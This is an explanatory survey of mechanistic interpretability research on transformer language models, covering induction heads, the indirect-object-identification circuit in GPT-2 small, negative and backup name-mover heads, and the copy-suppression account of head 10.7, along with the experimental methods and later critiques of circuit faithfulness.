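# How studies of single tasks uncovered general mechanisms in language models: copy suppression, successor heads and later cases

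## Attention heads, circuits and what makes a mechanism general

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Training produces a network's weights, often billions of numbers, but no description of the algorithm they implement. Researchers try to recover the algorithm from the weights and from the values the network computes as it runs. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they have often picked one narrow task and looked for the parts of the model responsible for it. A narrow task is a behaviour that appears on a small set of templated prompts with a clear right answer. The best-known case uses unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

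Some of the model parts that researchers found by studying single tasks later turned out to do a much broader job than the task suggested. Studying particular behaviours may in practice be the main way researchers find such general parts. To judge whether it is, we need to check how researchers first noticed each part and how good the evidence is that its job is general.

### From tokens to logits

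Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text.

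A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, supplies the starting vector, and each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but layers use it to pass information to later layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

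A transformer language model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head copies processed information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer consists of simple units called neurons and works on each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads in each. Head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, with both counts starting at zero.

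After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a component can favour "Mary" over "John" by raising the logit for "Mary" or by lowering the logit for "John".

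The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the final logits are also a sum, with one contribution from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP layer. A normalisation step just before the unembedding rescales the total, which complicates this slightly, but researchers usually hold the scale fixed or ignore it. This additivity makes it much easier to determine what a single head contributes.

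### What a head attends to and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues split an attention layer's output matrix into one block per head and showed that the layer's output is the sum of what each head computes separately. Textbook descriptions make the heads look entangled because they stack the results of all the heads and multiply the stack by the whole matrix.

Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the vector at the current position and the key matrix $W_K$ acts on the vector at each position the head can attend to. The match between a query and a key gives an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from the attended positions, and the output matrix $W_O$ puts it back into the residual stream. These matrices only ever matter in pairs, so one can write $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. With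 $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$ and its output at position $i$ are:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\,(x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j), \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

So where a head attends and what it writes once it attends there are separate matters, each with its own matrix. To make the two matrices readable, Elhage and colleagues multiplied them out to the vocabulary:

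$$\text{QK circuit: } W_E^T W_{QK} W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV circuit: } W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

The QK and OV tables each have a row and a column for every token. An entry in the QK table gives the attention score between a token at the current position and an earlier token. An entry in the OV table shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read. Researchers therefore look for structure, especially on the diagonal, where both tokens are the same. If the diagonal of the OV table is strongly positive, the head copies, so attending to "love" makes "love" a more likely next word. If it is strongly negative, attending to "love" makes "love" less likely.

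These tables are exact for heads in the first layer of a model. Deeper heads receive vectors to which earlier layers have already added things, and in GPT-2 small the first MLP layer's addition is especially important. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream straight after the first MLP layer. Prediction improved very slightly, with the average loss over 3,000 documents of web text falling from 3.047 to 3.044. GPT-2 small uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which may be why its later components rely so little on the raw embedding. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had earlier found that GPT-2 small could still do the Mary-and-John task with any one MLP layer removed, except the first.

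McDougall and colleagues therefore treat the output of the first MLP layer, computed from the token alone, as the token's effective embedding. The OV circuit becomes $W_U W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) use the same formula in other models and call it the "effective OV circuit".

A token's effective embedding approximates the input a head receives from that token, and not always closely. On the passages where head 10.7 helps GPT-2 small most, McDougall and colleagues restricted the head's input from its most-attended tokens to their effective embeddings. Its attention to those tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. When they instead used vectors computed through all the layers before the head, still with almost no context, the median drop was 0.06. Results that come only from multiplying weights therefore need to be checked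 on real text.

### Ablation, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads, and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is the part of the graph that produces a given behaviour. (The QK and OV "circuits" of a single head are circuits only in a looser sense, as paths through its weights.) To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains.

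Ablating a component, or switching it off, means replacing its output with something else. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Later components may depend on that average as a constant offset, and replacing the output with zeros gave noisy results. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines what the experiment measures. For the Mary-and-John task, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the ablation would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to find the answer.

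A head can affect a prediction directly, when its output stays in the residual stream until the unembedding converts it into logits. It can also act indirectly, when later heads and MLP layers read its output and change what they write. Plain ablation measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues separated them with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but, along chosen paths only, substituted the output that the head had produced on a different sentence.

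The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, by applying the unembedding to the residual stream there. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and found that GPT-2's guesses often move from nonsense, through words of roughly the right type, to something near the final answer well before the last layer. Copying can come later, as in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", where the model settled on the second "plasma" only in its very last layers. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caution, because the stream probably holds information that does not show up as a guess about the next token.

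The individual numbers in a residual-stream vector rarely mean anything on their own. Researchers address this by training a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They call these directions features, and a person can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the text on which it is active. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that number tokens share.

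### Induction heads

The first well-known general mechanism in language models came from a mathematical study of toy transformers rather than from a natural-language task. Elhage and colleagues analyzed models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. They found that a head in a one-layer model can learn little beyond three-token associations, in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the score of some next token. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the model they examined used their capacity for crude copying.

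Elhage and colleagues multiplied weight matrices in a two-layer model to see which second-layer heads drew on which first-layer heads. Nearly all the interaction ran from a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, into the keys of a few second-layer heads. This unusual link drew attention to the second-layer heads, which they named induction heads.

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. Given a sequence [A][B] ... [A], it predicts [B]. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, reaches "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token:

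1. At "Dursley", the previous-token head attends one step back and adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head forms a query from the current token. The query matches keys that carry the record "preceded by Mrs", so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The head's OV circuit copies, so attending to "Dursley" raises the logit of "Dursley".

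The record has to be in place before the induction head can match against it, so the circuit needs two layers, and ordinary one-layer models never develop it. The procedure works the same way whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with this mechanism, since the relevant QK term matched occurrences of the same token and the OV circuits copied.

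Analysing weights this way is much harder in large models with MLP layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They tracked 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters.

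Language models predict the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues call this ability in-context learning and measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In every model with more than one layer, the ability appeared abruptly, with the difference rising from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period.

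Timing alone is weak evidence, because the models might be learning to combine layers in general at that moment, with induction heads as only one result. Two interventions strengthen the case. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the researchers ablated induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning there rests on correlation and on analogy with the small models.

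Some heads that met the narrow definition also did more than repeat text. In a 40-layer model, one attended from a sentence in French or German to the word that should come next in the English version. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit encodes a combination of categories (month or colour, animal or fruit), and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads run the same algorithm on looser matches, with A and B standing for meanings instead of exact tokens. This is plausible, but there are few examples, and the translating head scored only 0.20 on the copying measure, against 0.89 for a head that repeats text literally. They guess that later layers do the rest of the processing.

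*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence for the looser version. It found induction heads throughout the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, with literal copying common in the early layers and fuzzier matching in later ones. One head matched rhymes, so at "gleam" it attended to the line break that had followed "dream". Its QK circuit paired a feature for the vowel sound at the current position with a feature for a line break after that sound. Its OV circuit copied the line break as in literal induction, so only the matching was looser in this head.

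### Three senses of "general"

Researchers call a mechanism general on quite different grounds, and evidence for one kind of generality is not evidence for the others.

A component may have the same role across all of a model's inputs. To show this, researchers have to test it on the full distribution, meaning ordinary text like the model's training data, rather than on task prompts alone, and measure how much of the component's effect the proposed role accounts for. McDougall and colleagues make a claim of this kind for head 10.7. This standard is demanding, and Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behavior on the full distribution rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

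A component may also play the same role in several tasks. This is easier to establish, because it only requires finding a head that two or more circuits share and checking that it does the same thing in each. It is also a weaker form of generality, since a few templated tasks cover a tiny part of what a language model processes, and the head could be doing something unrelated on other inputs.

The same role may also appear in different models, a possibility Gould and colleagues discuss as universality. They explain that if models of different sizes and designs form the same internal mechanisms, studying small models and narrow tasks may be the best way to understand large ones. If the mechanisms differ, researchers would do better to develop methods that apply to large models directly.

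Induction heads generalize very well across models, and reasonably well across tasks if one accepts the translation and pattern-matching examples. But heads with the same role can rely on different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second way to build an induction head, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. A test on repeated random tokens cannot show whether a given induction head has a single role across all inputs.

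Attention heads can be polysemantic, which means that a single head has several unrelated roles, and a narrow task that uses one of them gives no hint of the rest. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of a long word, and connects one line break to the previous one. A head can keep such roles separate on its own because it can write along many directions in the residual stream. A neuron can write along only one, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart.

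How many roles a head has also depends on how abstractly researchers describe them. Repeating a surname, translating a word and finishing a rhyme could be three roles, or a single role described as "match something earlier and copy what came next". A loose enough description would make almost any head look general. Researchers can guard against this by stating the role precisely enough that some examples could fail to fit, and then checking it on ordinary text.

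## 2022: a circuit for one sentence type, and heads that lowered the right answer

Wang and colleagues published their study of the Mary-and-John task in November 2022. They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing word is the indirect object, the person who receives something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the opening clause names two people, the main clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the next word should be the other person's name.

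The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. The right name's average probability was 49%. Most of the study uses the logit difference, which measures the choice between the two names but not how the model comes to predict a name at all.

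They chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm can solve it. While the paper was still forthcoming, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where most of the team worked, was looking for similar tasks. Its appeal, *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*, lists three requirements: the task occurs in ordinary training text, a simple rule solves it, and GPT-2 small follows that rule. Forming acronyms was another good candidate. Clearly defined tasks also make experiments easier, since researchers can generate thousands of prompts and change one name at a time. But such tasks may be easier to explain than most of what a model does, and the researchers themselves compared the choice to looking under a streetlight.

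The algorithm they had in mind has three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

### Path patching

To find out whether GPT-2 small does something like this, the team needed to know which of its 144 heads matter and which heads feed into which. Path patching measures the influence of one head, the sender, on one later part of the model, the receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of another head, or the residual stream just before the model converts it into logits. The procedure takes four steps:

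1. Run the model on an original prompt and on a second prompt that has three unrelated names in the same template. Store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, but hold every head at its stored output from the original. The sender is the exception and gets its output from the second prompt. The MLP layers compute as usual.
3. In this run, record the value that the receiver would take.
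4. Run the original prompt a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it compute normally, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

The other heads' outputs stay fixed in the second step, so the change can reach the receiver only along the residual stream and through MLP layers. The second prompt has no repeated name, so it has no right answer. If the logit difference drops sharply, the path from sender to receiver carried information needed for the task. If the difference rises, the sender was lowering the right name's score relative to the wrong name's.

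Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They worked backwards from the logits, looking first for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those heads.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The search produced 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. (In the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted the paper, Wang and colleagues give the number as 28.)

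| Class | Heads | Where they attend in the example | Role on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" back to the first "John" | record which word came before "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | mark the name as repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | the same, by another route |
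| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the last word to the second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the last word to "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from the last word to "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | from the last word to either name | raise "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

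The researchers found the name movers first because these heads had a large direct effect on the logits. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. A head's copy score is the percentage of cases in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

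A head that copies any name still has to attend to the right one. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These "S-inhibition" heads therefore suppress attention to the subject (S) of the sentence.

These heads could be passing on which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the place where "John" first stood). The team separated the two signals by replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names, or the same names in a different order. A simple sum fits the results well:

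$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name's position. $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore matters more than identity. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

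The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that carried an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Replacing them with outputs for a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

The induction heads played a surprising role. Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, which would be "went" in this sentence. Here the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the earlier "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the weights produce this behavior, but they concluded that a component's main function does not always describe everything it does.

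### Heads that write against the right name

When Wang and colleagues first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits, two of those with the strongest effects, 10.7 and 11.10, worked against the right answer. Removing the task information from them made GPT-2 small better at choosing "Mary" over "John". The two heads resemble name movers in nearly every respect, including where they attend, but they write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues recomputed the copy score with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, and the two heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. This means that when either head attends to a name, that name is almost always among the tokens whose logits it lowers most.

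Removing both heads, 10.7 and 11.10, gave the 26-head circuit an average logit difference of 4.07, well above the full model's 3.56. Removing only 10.7 gave 3.27, and removing only 11.10 gave 3.13. Leaving either head in was therefore enough to keep the circuit's preference for the right name below the full model's.

Wang and colleagues speculate that training produces these heads, even though they make the model worse at the task, because they help it "hedge" against large losses. The loss is logarithmic, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Lowering the probability of a correct token from 60% to 50% raises the loss by about 0.18 nats. If the copied name is wrong, and the probability taken from it raises the true token from 1% to 2%, this lowers the loss by about 0.69 nats. A head that always takes a little confidence away from copied names could therefore reduce the average loss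 even if the copied name is usually right.

They did not test the idea, and their prompts were badly suited to testing it. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, so a head that protects against mistakes would almost always look harmful on these prompts. A better test would use text where copying an earlier word is often wrong.

### Backup heads

Most classes in the circuit have several members that seem to do the same job. To check that they had not missed any name movers, the researchers removed the three they had found, all at once, by mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

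The researchers then repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. Both negative heads had a less negative effect than before, and the effect of head 10.7 became positive. Of the heads that now mattered, eight belonged to no other class and changed the logit difference by more than 2%. The researchers called these eight backup name movers and described the 2% cut-off as arbitrary.

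The class is mixed. Before the ablation, four of its heads already behaved much like weak name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 favoured the first "John", and head 9.7 attended to the second.

Backup heads make simple ablation experiments hard to interpret. Someone who only removed the name movers would conclude that they barely matter. Path patching gives a different result because it holds the other heads fixed, so they cannot compensate. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they had no direct evidence. Researchers now call such compensation self-repair, and McDougall and colleagues describe the IOI task as the first known example.

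### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit. Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $F$ is the average logit difference. To run the circuit, they mean-ablate each head at every token position where the circuit does not include it.

The first test, faithfulness, measures how close $F(C)$ is to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference. But a simpler circuit had a gap of only 0.1. It contained the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and two heads from each of the three earlier classes, but no negative or backup heads. So a researcher who looked only for a set of heads that reproduces the behaviour could have stopped there and missed heads 10.7 and 11.10.

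Completeness is more demanding. Suppose a model has two separate sets of heads that can each do the whole task. Either set alone would be faithful, but neither would be a full account of the model. The circuit and the model should therefore stay similar even after losing the same heads, which means that for every subset $K$ of the circuit

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. With 26 heads there are far too many subsets to try, so the team sampled them. The circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or one whole class at a time. It failed when they used a greedy search, which adds heads to $K$ one by one to make the mismatch as large as possible. The worst mismatch was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The simpler circuit scored about as badly on this search, though it did much worse with random sets and whole classes. The damaging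 sets mixed heads from several classes, such as 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, and the researchers could not say what was missing from their account.

For the last test, minimality, they checked that every head is needed. Once they had removed suitable other heads, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which the experiments let run normally. Removing all MLP layers after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, so the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore explain how information moves between words, but only part of what happens to it on the way.

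As a more practical check, the team used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. The team took prompts in which John gives Mary something and inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the gift. GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added sentence alone was not the cause. This is good evidence for the algorithm, although the researchers admit that someone could have devised these prompts without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" in these prompts, which the original analysis does not cover.

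Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% figure depends on seemingly minor choices in how the ablation is done. When they ablated the connections between heads instead of the heads' whole outputs, and kept track of token positions, the median score went well above 100%. Ablating at all token positions lowered the scores, and some combinations gave scores below zero, where the circuit assigns the wrong name a higher probability. Scores also varied a lot from prompt to prompt, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

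Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests. To pass them, the circuit and the full model had to outperform each other equally often, removing the circuit had to remove all information about how well the model does on a prompt, and no connection in the circuit could be superfluous. The IOI circuit failed all three, while the induction circuit passed two. Shi and colleagues also found that the published circuits were far from random pieces of a model. The IOI circuit seems to be a real part of how GPT-2 small does the task, but with unclear boundaries and some of the model's behavior left unexplained.

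### Other models and other text

Wang and colleagues hoped their findings would hold more widely. They compared narrow, detailed studies like theirs to work on model organisms in biology, where research on one species leads to discoveries about many. Their first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, gave mixed results. Again only a few heads affected the logits directly, but not all of these attended to the two names.

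*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a fuller reconstruction of the circuit in GPT-2 medium, with duplicate detection, inhibition and mover heads similar to those found earlier. The only active negative head, 19.1, helps the model because it lowers the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. It was the most important head for the logit difference, as measured by path patching.

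More recent evidence suggests that the overall route generalizes better than the individual heads. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searched for small subspaces of the activations instead of heads, in six models from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In all six, the task depended on two subspaces, one at the repeated name and one at the final word, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Reversing either subspace made the model choose the wrong name. Removing both brought scores on the 2022 prompts close to chance (0.5), at 0.52 to 0.71. The two positions match the circuit found in GPT-2 small, where the duplicate token and induction heads write at the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads and name movers write at the final word. Schiffman also notes that tracing circuits head by head has not carried over to larger models.

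The class names also may not describe the heads outside these prompts. Nearly all the measurements in the 2022 study used the templates, and even the copy score, which relies mostly on the weights, used only names as input. "Negative name mover" describes what heads 10.7 and 11.10 do in sentences where one person gives or says something to another. In other text, they might lower the logits of names only, lower the logits of any word they attend to, or do something else.

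The same caution applies to the name movers. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of head 9.6 into independent directions and looked at which ones mattered for the task. One direction separated names from words for actions such as "went" and "gave". Another responded to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention than at later ones, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues did not establish what each direction causes the model to do, so these are better read as candidate roles. They still suggest that "name mover" does not fully describe the head, even on the task it was named for.

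Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small outside the IOI task, on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. They measured how every head affected the logit of the correct next token. Most of the name movers and backup heads raised it, and the negative heads lowered it. This suggested that 10.7 and 11.10 act against copying whatever the token, and the paper mentions it as an early sign that such heads matter beyond IOI. But random tokens are no closer to normal text than the IOI templates are. A year later, McDougall and colleagues examined 10.7 on ordinary web pages and identified its main role as copy suppression.

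## 2023: negative name movers reinterpreted as copy suppression

In an October 2023 paper, McDougall and colleagues argued that head 10.7 lowers the logit of any token that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the context. They named this copy suppression. On this account, the head suppresses "Mary" in the Mary-and-John sentences because the name movers have just raised that token's logit. It would do the same to a brand, a city or a drug, since the mechanism isn't specific to people's names.

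### The three steps

Their standard example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war". McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, report that GPT-2 small ends it with "love" if one ablates head 10.7. With the head in place, three things happen at the word "and":

1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a word already in the context.
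2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love", because "love" is what the model currently predicts.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

The head can raise the probability of "war" without identifying it as the right answer. Probabilities must sum to one, so when the head makes "love" less likely, other tokens, including "war", become more likely.

An invented example with only two possible next tokens shows the arithmetic. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a logit of 5 and "war" a logit of 4, and the head then takes 2 off "love":

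| | Logit of "love" | Logit of "war" | Probability of "war" | Loss if "war" comes next | Loss if "love" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 5 | 4 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| After suppression | 3 | 4 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |

If the text continues with "war", suppression saves 1 nat. If the text really does repeat "love", suppression costs 1 nat. Let $q$ be the share of such cases in which the copied word is right. The average change in loss is then

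$$q \cdot 1 - (1-q)\cdot 1 = 2q - 1$$

so this much suppression pays off only if the copy is right less than half the time. Before the head acted, the model gave "love" a probability of 73%. If "love" really did follow in 73% of such cases, the head would make the predictions worse. Copy suppression can lower the average loss only where the earlier layers are too confident in copying. The amount matters as well. If the copy is right exactly half the time, taking 2 off its logit leaves the average loss at 0.81, while taking 1 off would reduce it to 0.69.

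### Where head 10.7 helps most

McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public replica of the web text used to train GPT-2, to study what the head does on the full distribution. They first checked whether it affects the output directly or through later heads and MLP layers. Ablating its direct path to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102 nats, from about 3.03, while ablating its indirect paths raised the loss by only 0.0016. Explaining what the head writes directly to the logits therefore accounts for most of its contribution.

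They then looked at the completions where ablating the head did the most damage. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect, and the researchers drew a sample from these. They counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

- According to the logit lens, the ten most likely next tokens just before the head included one from the context.
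- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- That token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled completions met all three. In one, about millions of Adobe users with easy-to-guess passwords, the earlier layers predicted "Adobe" again after "easy-to-guess", but the actual next word was "passwords". In another, the model was about to repeat "cocaine" after "cocaine and", but the actual next word was "alcohol".

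This is good evidence of what the head does when it is most useful, but the sample contains only completions where the head helped. Across all of OpenWebText, head 10.7 made predictions worse almost as often as it improved them. This is less odd than it sounds, because most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, and two heads (8.10 and 9.5) have one on more than half, although their average effect is beneficial.

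### Reading the mechanism from the weights

If head 10.7 suppresses whatever it attends to, this should be visible in its OV circuit even without any text. McDougall and colleagues took each token in the vocabulary, gave the circuit only that token's effective embedding (the output of the first MLP layer), and computed the resulting change in all 50,257 logits. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. For 98.86%, it was in the lowest 5%, a much looser condition, since 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens.

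The result might not carry over to real text, where the head also receives information about the context. To check, the researchers collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head put more than 10% of its attention on the earlier token. In 78.24% of these pairs, the earlier token was among the ten that the head lowered most. This is slightly below the figure from the weights but close enough to suggest that the idealised test describes real behaviour.

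Many of the tokens that escape suppression are function words such as "of", "that", "their" and "the". The head also suppresses words related to the attended token. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a closely related one, such as a plural, a capitalised form or a word with the same root. In a text about "America's private prisons", for example, the head suppressed "prison". Some of this is unavoidable because related words have similar vectors, but McDougall and colleagues found more than they thought similarity could explain. They suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be the better description.

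The QK circuit should show the other half of the mechanism, which is that the head looks for the predicted token. A component that raises the logit of "love" does so by adding a vector that points along the unembedding direction of "love". The researchers therefore used unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row of this table ranks every possible context token by how strongly the head would attend to it if the model were predicting one particular token. In 95.72% of rows, the predicted token itself ranked first.

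A baseline comparison showed that head 10.7 responds to predictions and not just to repetition. The comparison was needed because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that merely looks for earlier copies of the *current* word might also do well on the test. The researchers put embeddings on both sides, as if "love" were the word just read and not the word predicted next, and the match became much weaker. In a version of the test that included bias terms, the median rank of the matching token fell from 1st to between 64th and 79th, depending on the embedding used. Head 3.0, one of the duplicate token heads from the Mary-and-John circuit, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 when the query was the current token and over 1,900 when the query was a predicted one.

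### How much of the head this explains

Neither test shows how much of the head's activity on real text consists of copy suppression. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything except copy suppression. It changes the head's output, a weighted sum of one vector per attended token, in two ways:

1. In the QK part, it keeps the vectors from the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point, according to the logit lens. It replaces all the others with their averages.
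2. In the OV part, it reduces each vector to its component along the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and keeps that component only if it is negative.

At the "and" in "All's fair in love and", the head may attend to several words, but only its effect on the logit of "love" is kept, and only if it lowers that logit.

If copy suppression is most of what the head does, this drastic cut should change the model's output very little. The researchers measured the change with the KL divergence, which compares the model's normal probabilities $\pi$ with the probabilities $\pi'$ after an ablation:

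$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_i \pi_i \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText for the copy-suppression-preserving ablation ($D_{CSPA}$) and for plain mean ablation of the head's direct effect ($D_{MA}$), and defined

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{CSPA}}{D_{MA}}$$

| Ablation | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK part only | 95.2% |
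| OV part only | 81.1% |
| Both parts | 76.9% |

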